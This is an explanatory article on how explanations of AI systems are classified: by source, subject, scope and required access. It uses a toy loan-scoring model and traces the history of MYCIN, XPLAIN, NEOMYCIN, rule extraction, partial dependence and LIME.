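# How explanations of AI systems are classified: who explains, what is explained, how widely it holds and what access it needs

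## Four questions to ask of any explanation of an AI system

An explanation of an AI system is an account, meant for people, of why the system gave a particular output or how it arrives at its outputs in general. Most current systems rest on machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a body of data, and no engineer writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Research on recovering those rules, or at least something useful about them, is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process", which is broad enough to include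 accounts that are mistaken or unintelligible.

This broad definition covers objects as different as a heat map over an X-ray, a one-page decision tree and a chatbot's written account of its own answer. Four questions help to sort them. Does the model produce the explanation itself, or does something else? Does the explanation concern the output, or the process that led to it? Does it cover one decision or all of them? What does the explainer need access to? Published classifications also use other criteria. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), for example, lists the format of the explanation and the type of data alongside scope and method.

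### A model, an explainer and a loan

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a neural network as a pipeline, x → h → y. The network takes an input x, computes intermediate values h, and uses them to compute the output y. In their scheme, an explanation helps someone answer a question q about what information from x is present in h and how that information influences y. The scheme doesn't require a neural network or restrict who answers the question, so an explainer can be anything that takes a model M and a question q and returns an answer E, such as a statistician, a separate program, another model, or M itself.

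Consider a loan model small enough to check by hand. It reads three yes/no features of an applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: a, a stable income; b, low debt; c, a long credit history. It computes

score = 2a + b + 2ac

and approves the loan when the score is 3 or more. The product ac equals 1 only if a and c both do, so a long credit history earns its two points only in combination with a stable income. Here x is the triple (a, b, c), h consists of the three terms and their sum, and y is the verdict.

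Applicant A answers yes to all three questions, so her inputs are (1, 1, 1). Her terms are 2, 1 and 2, which add up to a score of 5, and the model approves her application. Applicant B has a stable income but heavy debt and a short credit history, so his inputs are (1, 0, 0). His terms are 2, 0 and 0, his score is 2, and the model refuses his.

### Source, subject, scope and access

The source of an explanation is whatever produces it. A self-explanation comes from the model whose behaviour it explains. If the bank's program prints "This application earned 2 points; approval takes 3" under B's refusal, the loan model has explained itself. An external explainer is a separate algorithm or model, such as a second program that resubmits B's form with one answer changed and reports, "With low debt, B would have got the loan." Schneider's (2024) survey, *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, treats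 this distinction as a separate dimension because language models can write accounts of their own answers. In a borderline case, Li and colleagues train a copy of a language model to explain the original. They call the result self-explanation only in a loose sense, since the training changes the copy.

The subject is what the explanation accounts for. A decision explanation identifies what in the input produced the output, such as "B's heavy debt and short credit history together cost him the loan." A process explanation gives the steps or the internal computation, such as "The model gave B 2 points for income and none for debt or credit history, and 2 is less than 3." Decision explanations vary in how much they reveal. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) separates accounts that only name the attributes a system used from accounts of how it used them.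 B gains more from learning that either low debt or a long credit history would have been enough than from learning only that the model used those two features. Phillips and colleagues use "process" more broadly, to cover the design, data and documentation behind a system, so an explanation they call process-based may not describe the steps from x to y.

Scope is the range of inputs for which an explanation holds. A local explanation covers one decision on one input: "Without her stable income, A would not have got the loan." A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs: "Nobody without a stable income gets a loan." An explanation can also fall between the two. "Among applicants with low debt, income alone settles the outcome" is true and covers four of the eight possible applicants. Schneider points out that generative models need a further sense of scope, because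 the output may be a whole essay and an explanation may address all of its attributes or just one, such as tone.

Explanations also differ in how much access to the system the explainer needs. With black-box access, the explainer can only submit inputs and see outputs. This is enough to produce the explanation "Changing B's debt from high to low turns the refusal into an approval." With white-box access, the explainer can read the model's internals. In a neural network, these include the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the intermediate values for a given input) and the gradients (how fast the output changes as an input or a weight changes). With white-box access to the loan model, the explainer can produce the explanation "The formula has a term that rewards a long credit history only in applicants with a stable income."

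All four questions apply to every explanation. The line under B's refusal, for example, is a self-explanation, concerns the process, is local, and draws on an internal value, the score.

### Grades of access

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software and security testing, and research on auditing has done the most to describe the levels of access between them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access.

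| Access | What the explainer can reach | On the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its choice | The verdict on any form it submits |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | The score as well as the verdict |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, through an interface that prevents copying of the parameters | Tests on the formula that the bank's own server runs |
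| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | The formula |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, results of internal tests | The past loans to which the bank fitted the formula |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as levels that each include the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could have all the bank's past loan records without querying the model.

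Authors define white-box, grey-box and black-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box access and reserve white-box for evaluators who may also choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. Authors also differ on training data, which Schneider includes in white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as that of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of tool use, but no model internals. Charnock and colleagues count a language model's raw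 chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer, as black-box information. The term "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the explainer could read.

The loan model lets us calculate what each grade of access reveals. An explainer that sees only verdicts, even for all eight possible forms, cannot tell the bank's formula from 2a + b + c with the same threshold of 3. The two formulas approve and refuse exactly the same applicants, although the simpler one contains no interaction between income and credit history. An explainer that sees the scores can tell the formulas apart, because A scores 5 under the bank's formula and 4 under the other. The eight scores determine the coefficients, but not how the program does the sum. It might compute 2a(1 + c) + b, which always gives the same number by different steps, so the explainer would need to see the code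 to know which steps the program uses.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

"Post hoc" describes when an explanation is produced, after training or after the output, while "external" describes what produces it. Many post hoc explanations are also external because they come from separate programs. But when someone asks a chatbot why it gave the answer it has just given, the reply is post hoc and comes from the model itself. The usual opposite of post hoc is interpretable by design, which means that people can follow the model directly. A model can be interpretable by design without explaining itself. The loan formula is an example, because a reader has to work out the explanation from it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) allows for the reverse, a model that generates explanations of its own decisions although people cannot follow its workings. Post hoc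 methods can also be applied to transparent models. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of a decision tree to which someone applies permutation feature importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after one feature's values are shuffled.

The same work ties "model-agnostic" to black-box access by definition, because a method that works on any type of model can rely only on inputs and outputs, not on weights or structure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise lists being model-agnostic among the merits of black-box audits. The reverse does not hold, since a method that needs only black-box access may still suit only one type of model. For example, asking a model for its reasons in plain English requires only a text box, but it is useless on a loan formula. An engineer with full access to a model's weights can also choose a model-agnostic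 method and ignore the weights.

People confuse global explanations with process explanations because both seem to be about "how the model works". "Nobody without a stable income gets a loan" is a global explanation that holds for every applicant but doesn't describe any step of the computation. "2 + 0 + 0 = 2, which is less than 3" describes the computation, but only for one applicant. The rival formula 2a + b + c leads to the same decisions by different steps, so any global statement about who gets a loan is true of both models or of neither, while an accurate account of their steps has to differ. The two formulas are therefore a counterexample to an assumption that tests of explanations often make, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies this as one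 of three assumptions behind the tests then in use.

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned about a confusion with worse consequences, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and plausibility is how well it convinces people. A loan officer will probably accept the explanation that A got her loan because she keeps her debt low, even though with heavy debt she would have scored 4 and still got the loan. The same officer may well object if told that a long credit history is worth nothing to an applicant without a stable income, although the formula works that way.

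Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing in the model's reasoning. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they ask researchers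 to measure how faithful an explanation is. They hold models that are supposedly interpretable by design to the same tests as post hoc methods.

The gap is easy to miss with language models because their explanations read so well. Li and colleagues observe that these explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents contrary evidence from five model families. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour better than explanations of the same answers by a model from outside the family. Better prediction does not prove that an explanation retraces the computation, but fluency alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the rival explanations also came from state-of-the-art models.

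### What an applicant, a developer and an auditor need

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a refusal much like B's. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient, and the assessing company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For B, that means a local decision explanation ("with low debt you would have got the loan") rather than the formula 2a + b + 2ac. The Court also requires the explanation to describe the procedure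 "actually applied", so a plausible account of the decision is not sufficient on its own.

A developer usually wants to repair something, so the process matters. Sheh and Monteath warn that an explanation made by observing a system from outside may fit its behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault, and that the user may be unable to tell. The formula 2a + b + c matches every verdict of the loan model, but a developer who worked from it would look for a term that the model does not contain.

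Auditors have to reach conclusions about all of a model's decisions with whatever access its owner grants. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, rule out failures. An auditor can test the loan model on all eight possible forms, but cannot test a language model on every possible prompt. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of the most advanced models often had only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it. Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access, since even output probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture.

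## Expert systems that explained their own reasoning, 1970s to early 1990s

An expert system gives advice in a specialised field by applying rules that its builders have collected from human experts. Because people wrote the rules, it seemed that the program could explain its advice simply by showing users the rules it had applied. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University set the pattern in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program designed to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them.

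MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own book, describes how Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the program's current question. The team saw that an English version would help physicians too. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Some years later, the project surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

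### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule has a premise, a conclusion and a number for how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. Rule 9, for example, concludes with strength 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is spherical and gram-negative (one of two groups into which a staining test sorts bacteria). The program works backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that have conclusions about identity and tests their premises. If it cannot yet settle a premise, settling it becomes a new goal, and the program looks for further rules or asks the physician.

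*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) describes the record that MYCIN uses to explain its reasoning. During a consultation, MYCIN builds a "history tree" in which each node is a goal. The node lists the rules tried for that goal, whether each one succeeded, and why any failed. The WHY command moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that produced it.

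In one example, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program moves up one level and prints Rule 37, which uses the answer to help determine the organism's category. It separates the premises already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that also holds, the rule concludes with strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. The physician types WHY again, and the program moves up another level to show that Rule 3 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

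The physician now asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. Rule 27 supplied that conclusion with strength 0.8, and the alternative, that the organism cannot tolerate oxygen, with strength 0.2. Finally, the physician asks HOW about the gram stain, and the program replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. The physician can trace the reasoning no further, because each branch ends in an answer the physician gave.

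MYCIN also distinguished local from global explanations. It answered questions that named something in the current case, such as "ORGANISM-1", from the record of the consultation, and other questions from its general knowledge. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1, it looked up the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported that one premise, that the organism was spherical, was false. When asked how it decides in general that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, it replied that the relevant rules mostly use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and offered to print the rules.

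All of this is self-explanation, since the same program gave the advice and explained it. An interpreter applied the rules, and separate routines, which Scott and colleagues call specialists, read the rules and the history tree and composed the replies. The specialists did not read the interpreter's code. The programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into each specialist, so MYCIN could have misreported its own behaviour if they had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists. Apart from that risk, the explanations were faithful by construction, because the program printed the rules it had run.

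### Steps without reasons

Faithfully replaying an expert system's rules does not explain why anyone should believe them. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out well, and the cook can list every step but cannot justify any of them. Similarly, if B, the applicant whom the loan model refused, asked why a stable income earns two points, he would find the number 2 in the formula but no reason for it.

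In the spring of 1979, Swartout sat with medical students and fellows while they ran the Digitalis Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. He recorded their questions and answered them himself. Some asked how the program calculated something, which a translation of the code could answer. Others asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The programmers had taken this effect into account, but it was not in the code.

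Translating code into English also makes the medical reasoning hard to see among the bookkeeping. When the Advisor explained how it had dealt with a patient's underactive thyroid, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but never stated plainly that it was going to cut the dose. Johanna Moore and Swartout later named the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation myth". *Approaching Principles of XAI*, by Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, uses the phrase to sum up the weakness of the first generation of expert systems.

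William Clancey reached a similar conclusion by trying to teach with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, presented them to medical students, and he found that the rules left out much of what a student needs. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN had the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who knows the reason can also see when to break the rule, such as when an infection might kill the child.

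Some premises in MYCIN's rules were included for non-medical reasons. One rule concludes that certain bacteria may be causing a patient's meningitis if, among other things, the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age premise stops the program from asking about drinking when the patient is a child, because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student reading the rule might wrongly infer that the bacteria are more likely to infect adults. Similarly, when a user wondered why MYCIN had asked about one risk factor before another, the reason was often that someone had entered one rule into the system before the other.

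Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons for the rules

XPLAIN has a program write the code and record the reasons for it, which human programmers might discard. This automatic programmer, the Writer, uses a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model holds facts about what causes what, much as a textbook does. The domain principles are general methods, such as how to allow for a drug's dangers. The Writer starts from an abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and breaks it into more and more specific goals until it reaches operations the computer can carry out. XPLAIN keeps the resulting tree of goals, called the refinement structure, after the program is finished and uses it to produce explanations.

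The goal of one principle is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. Its pattern matches any finding in the domain model that causes a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes. For each match, its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise leave the dose unchanged. In the simplified model that Swartout uses as an illustration, the pattern matches low potassium and high calcium. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The Writer therefore produces two tests, one for potassium and one for calcium, and stores the causal chain that led to each.

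The Writer must also handle patients who have both findings. Before it allows two reductions, it checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, since reducing the dose for both would then count one problem twice, and that their effects are at least additive. It then requires each reduction to be a multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one run, the patient's calcium level was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

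When the program asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", it now gives the causal chain: low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the physician types "why?" again at the next question, about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that points out the analogy with potassium.

The new design also exposed an error in the old Digitalis Advisor, which had treated myxedema, the thyroid condition behind the factor of 0.67, as increasing the heart's sensitivity to digitalis. This treatment of myxedema did not pass the Writer's test that effects must add up. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The condition therefore belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old program's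 trace had recorded the reduction accurately, but it could not have shown that the reasoning behind the reduction was wrong.

XPLAIN can justify its advice only as far as its domain model goes. It can cite the link between calcium and the heartbeat, for example, but cannot explain why that link holds. Clancey observes that causal explanations have no natural end, and that the one for tetracycline soon reaches chemical bonding. XPLAIN also could not explain its checks on whether effects were additive, although Swartout thought physicians would want to know. His system covered major portions of the Digitalis Advisor, but not all of it. He gives examples of its improved explanations but reports no trial of them with users.

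The method also works only for programs built this way from the start. Swartout considered the opposite approach, a system that works out the principles behind any finished program. He found the idea enticing but expected such a system to need the same medical knowledge as XPLAIN and to face ambiguity, since different reasons can lead to the same code. Researchers who extracted rules from trained neural networks had to take this approach because nobody had written any rules to begin with. Swartout continued to focus on design. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, by Neches, Swartout and Moore, argues that failing to record the reasoning behind a system makes it hard to maintain as well as hard to explain.

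### NEOMYCIN: making the strategy explicit

XPLAIN supplied reasons for individual steps. Clancey also wanted to explain the order of the steps, because a student of diagnosis has to learn what to consider first. MYCIN had a plan of a sort, which was to establish whether there was an infection, then whether the infection was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial. But this plan existed only in the order of the premises inside its rules, where the program could not distinguish it from medical fact.

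Clancey separates three kinds of knowledge that a rule leaves unstated. Support is the justification for the rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. Structure is how the field organises its concepts, such as the division of a disease's causes into common and unusual ones. Strategy is the plan for working through them. Davis had already written meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules, but they were too specific to teach anything general. One of them puts rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about another group of bacteria when the infection is a pelvic abscess, but the underlying principle, that a physician should consider common causes first, is not stated anywhere.

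In NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN's rule base, the meta-rules mention no diseases. One is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." It comes after the meta-rule for common causes, an order Clancey marked as deliberate. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes listed in its structural knowledge, finds several groups of bacteria, and checks each in turn. Before it asks about a specific risk factor such as a low white blood cell count, it asks whether the patient's defences against infection are weakened in general, as a physician would. MYCIN could ask the general question first only if it was given extra medical rules, such as one that infers that a patient without immune suppression has not had steroids.

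Diane Warner Hasling and Clancey then gave NEOMYCIN its own versions of WHY and HOW. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that a plain translation of the rules no longer produced useful explanations. A physician learns little from "Pursue unusual causes" until the explainer fills in which disease and which causes. During the rebuilding, Clancey and his colleagues also spent many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules to find out what each premise was for.

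When MYCIN asked its questions in an arbitrary order, no faithful explanation of that order could be helpful, so a better explainer would not have been enough. The program itself had to reason differently before its explanations could be both sensible and true.

### Conclusions, knowledge and control

By the end of the 1980s, researchers could sort these efforts by what they explained. B. Chandrasekaran, Michael Tanner and John Josephson at Ohio State University distinguished three types of explanation. *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) illustrates them with invented exchanges about a patient with cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile.

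A trace-based explanation connects the conclusion to the data of the case. For example, the program diagnosed cholestasis because the patient has jaundice, high bilirubin in the blood and an X-ray that suggests an obstruction. A user may then ask why high bilirubin indicates cholestasis. The answer is a knowledge justification, which doesn't depend on this patient's data. It might cite a textbook, a record of past cases, the fact that the disease would account for the symptom, or a model of how the body works. A strategic explanation covers how the program controls its search. For example, the program never considered portal hypertension because it had ruled out circulatory diseases, and it doesn't examine special cases of a category it has ruled out.

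Builders can attach a justification to each piece of knowledge when they enter it, because the justification stays the same from case to case. Trace-based and strategic explanations depend on what happens in a particular run, and there are too many possible runs to write these explanations in advance.

Knowledge justification is hard to classify as either a decision or a process explanation. "Borrowers with low debt default less often" may be a good reason to give an applicant a point for low debt, but it describes borrowers rather than the loan model, and it would still be true if the model ignored debt. A justification can therefore be correct without being the reason for the program's behavior. XPLAIN tied the two together by generating the program's code from the justification.

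### Reconstructive explanation

Chandrasekaran also describes two ways to obtain the content of an explanation. A system can introspect by searching the record of its own problem-solving and the knowledge it used. Or it can "concoct" an explanation, an argument that makes the conclusion plausible without regard to how the system reached it. He compares the second way to a mathematical proof, which persuades readers although it may not resemble how the mathematician found the theorem. His group concentrated on introspection, and he points to Michael Wick's work for the alternative.

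Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, start from the complaint that traces serve the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. They argue that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. They therefore treat explanation as a separate problem and give it to a separate program. The expert system runs as before, and once it has reached a conclusion, the explainer uses its own knowledge to build a causal chain from the data to that conclusion.

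Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the system's line of reasoning from the explainer's line of explanation, which takes some elements from the reasoning but may connect them in new ways. He defends this by comparing the explainer to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and, when asked, fill the gaps from textbooks and other knowledge. Wick suggests that this may partly account for the quality of their explanations. The separation also lets people who build expert systems use a strategy too complicated for users to follow, because the explainer can present a simpler one.

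Reconstructive explanations sacrifice faithfulness. A trace for applicant B would show the sum 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and the threshold of 3. A reconstructive explainer with access to a lending textbook might produce the explanation that heavy debt leaves B little money for repayments, and that his short credit history gives the bank no evidence that he repays what he borrows. B would probably prefer this to the sum. But a loan officer who mistook it for the model's reasoning could wrongly expect someone without a stable income to get a loan if they had low debt and a long credit history. That applicant would score only 1, for low debt, because the formula gives no points for a long credit history without a stable income.

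The comparison with a mathematical proof is only partly reassuring. A valid proof establishes its theorem however the mathematician found it, but arguments for a diagnosis are weaker, and a resourceful explainer can often find a plausible one for a wrong diagnosis. Swartout wanted explanations partly so that users could notice when a program had gone beyond its expertise. A trace may show the physician, who remains responsible for the treatment, a rule that plainly doesn't suit the patient, whereas a reconstructed argument may hide it. Critics have since raised the same objection to language models that give reasons after the fact.

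Swartout had criticised explanations that programmers write in advance and store as text, because anyone can change the code without updating the text. A reconstructive explainer also has this maintenance problem, because programmers can change the expert system without updating the explainer's separate body of knowledge.

Swartout accepted some simplification and proposed that XPLAIN might tell "white lies", as teachers do. The latest Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, while an older version reduced it by a fixed amount once potassium was below a threshold. The program could explain the older, simpler method first, then use a record of the differences to explain how the latest version actually worked. This proposal includes a correction, which reconstructive explanation does not require.

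Explainers differ in how much they take from the trace. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, by Kühn and Birk, describes a tool that reconstructs lines of reasoning that could justify whichever part of a manufacturing plan the user questions. It does not rely on the trace, so such a tool could give identical explanations for two planners that arrived at the same plan by different methods.

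Wick acknowledges that reconstruction raises difficult issues but sees a use for the gap between the two lines. If a second route leads to the same hypothesis, the expert system could raise its confidence in that hypothesis. If the explainer finds exceptions while trying to justify a rule the system has learned from experience, the rule may need revision. Workshops in 1988 and 1990 had included "heated discussion" about whether explanation should count as a problem-solving task in its own right. At the 1993 workshop, most participants supported the idea. However, they endorsed reconstruction as a substitute for access to the system's actual method only for some classes of user and only in comparative explanations, such as why the system had not reached some other conclusion.

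## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone, 1990s to 2017

Expert systems could print their rules, but researchers in the early 1990s who wanted rules from a neural network had to extract them from the trained model. Some examined the network's weights, while others gave it inputs and studied its outputs. The second approach led to methods that work on any type of model. At first these methods described whole models, but by 2017 the best known ones explained single decisions.

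### Rules from a trained network

In a 1995 survey of rule extraction, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted the techniques by how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional techniques use the weights to derive a rule for each unit of the network, then combine the rules. Pedagogical techniques treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic techniques mix the two, for example by using the weights to guide an algorithm that otherwise learns from inputs and outputs. This classification was an early form of the distinction between white-box and black-box access, though the survey applied it only to neural networks.

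The loan model, with its score of 2a + b + 2ac, can be written as a small network. A hidden unit h switches on when an applicant has both a stable income (a) and a long credit history (c). The output unit adds up 2a + b + 2h and approves the loan if the total is at least 3. A decompositional technique looks for combinations of signals that reach 3, and finds a with b, a with h, and b with h. Since h means "a and c", these become "a and b", "a and c", and "a, b and c". The last is redundant, which leaves the rule "approve if a and (b or c)".

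A pedagogical technique submits forms instead, and eight forms cover every possibility.

| Stable income (a) | Low debt (b) | Long history (c) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Refuse (applicant B) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Approve (applicant A) |

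The verdicts alone are enough to infer the same rule, because nobody without a stable income succeeds, and the only person with a stable income who fails has neither low debt nor a long history. But the verdicts don't reveal that unit h exists, so how the model reaches them remains unknown.

Trying every form soon becomes impossible, since 30 yes/no features allow more than a billion. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that chooses which inputs to run through the network as it builds a decision tree. It splits the inputs by the test that best separates those the network accepts from those it rejects, then repeats this in each branch. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples in the lower branches because every split divides a fixed set of data, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that belong in a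 branch and use the network to label them. On the loan model, the first test would be for a stable income. Applicants without one are refused, and the rest are tested for low debt and then, if they fail that, for a long credit history.

The measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree gives the same answer as the network. Craven and Shavlik report that their trees kept "a high level of fidelity" while remaining accurate and comprehensible, and that the algorithm scales to large networks. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* later used TREPAN to produce a tree that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network did. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than high fidelity, because the tree and the network can make mistakes on different questions. If each is right on 60% of yes/no questions, they might agree on as few as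 20% of them.

High fidelity can also hide the one error that matters to somebody. The rule "approve everyone with a stable income" matches the loan model on every form except B's, which is seven out of eight, a fidelity of 87.5%. Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a common fidelity measure that compares the two models on the inputs used to train the surrogate, the simpler model that imitates the original. High fidelity on those inputs does not guarantee high fidelity on others. The same survey lists TREPAN as model-specific, although the algorithm only queries the network and could query any other classifier.

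### Partial dependence

A tree that imitates a complicated model closely may itself be too large to read. Jerome Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) offered a more modest global summary, the partial dependence of a model's output on one feature. To calculate it, one sets the feature to a chosen value for everyone in the data, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve:

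PD_j(v) = average over all people i of f(v, the other features of i)

Suppose all eight loan forms are equally common. The average score would be 3.5 if everyone had a stable income and 0.5 if nobody did, so income (a) has an average effect of 3. The average score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 when everyone's debt goes from high to low, and by the same amount when everyone's credit history goes from short to long, so debt (b) and credit history (c) each have an average effect of 1.

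The last two numbers look alike, but the effects behind them differ. Low debt adds one point for every applicant. A long credit history adds two points for applicants with a stable income and none for the others, so nobody gains the average of one. Partial dependence on single features doesn't show this interaction. A plot of both features together would, but someone would first have to suspect that income and credit history interact.

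This calculation also needs the score, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box information. The distinction rarely matters to users of these methods, because many classifiers return a probability with each answer, but it does matter when a system returns only the answer.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple surrogate that imitates the model only near the input being explained, instead of describing the whole model. They pointed out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

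LIME first describes the input in terms that people understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of similar pixels make up an image, even if the model itself uses something more obscure. It then makes many altered copies by removing some of the words or greying out some of the patches, and asks the model about each copy. Finally it fits a surrogate g to the answers, usually a weighted sum of a few features. It picks the g that minimises

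L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the model, z stands for each altered copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than K words. The weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by the chosen width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes.

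The LIME paper's best-known example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly labels 94% of posts it has not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. These word counts independently support LIME's explanation, so they are better evidence for the method than people finding its output sensible. In the same paper, non-experts used LIME's explanations to pick the classifier that would do better on real-world data, and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words.

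For B, let D² be the number of answers changed on his form, and choose σ so that each change cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. Fitting a weighted sum to the scores of all eight forms, with no complexity penalty, gives

g = 2.4a + b + 1.6c − 0.32

This explanation tells B that low debt or a long history would raise his score, which the verdict alone does not. It is approximate, giving B's own form 2.08 points when the model gives 2. The coefficients also depend on the width σ, and the loan model provides no basis for choosing it. If σ is so large that every form counts equally, the coefficients become 3, 1 and 1 for every applicant, which are the average effects from partial dependence. If σ is very small, B's coefficients approach 2, 1 and 2, the effects of changing one answer at a time on his form.

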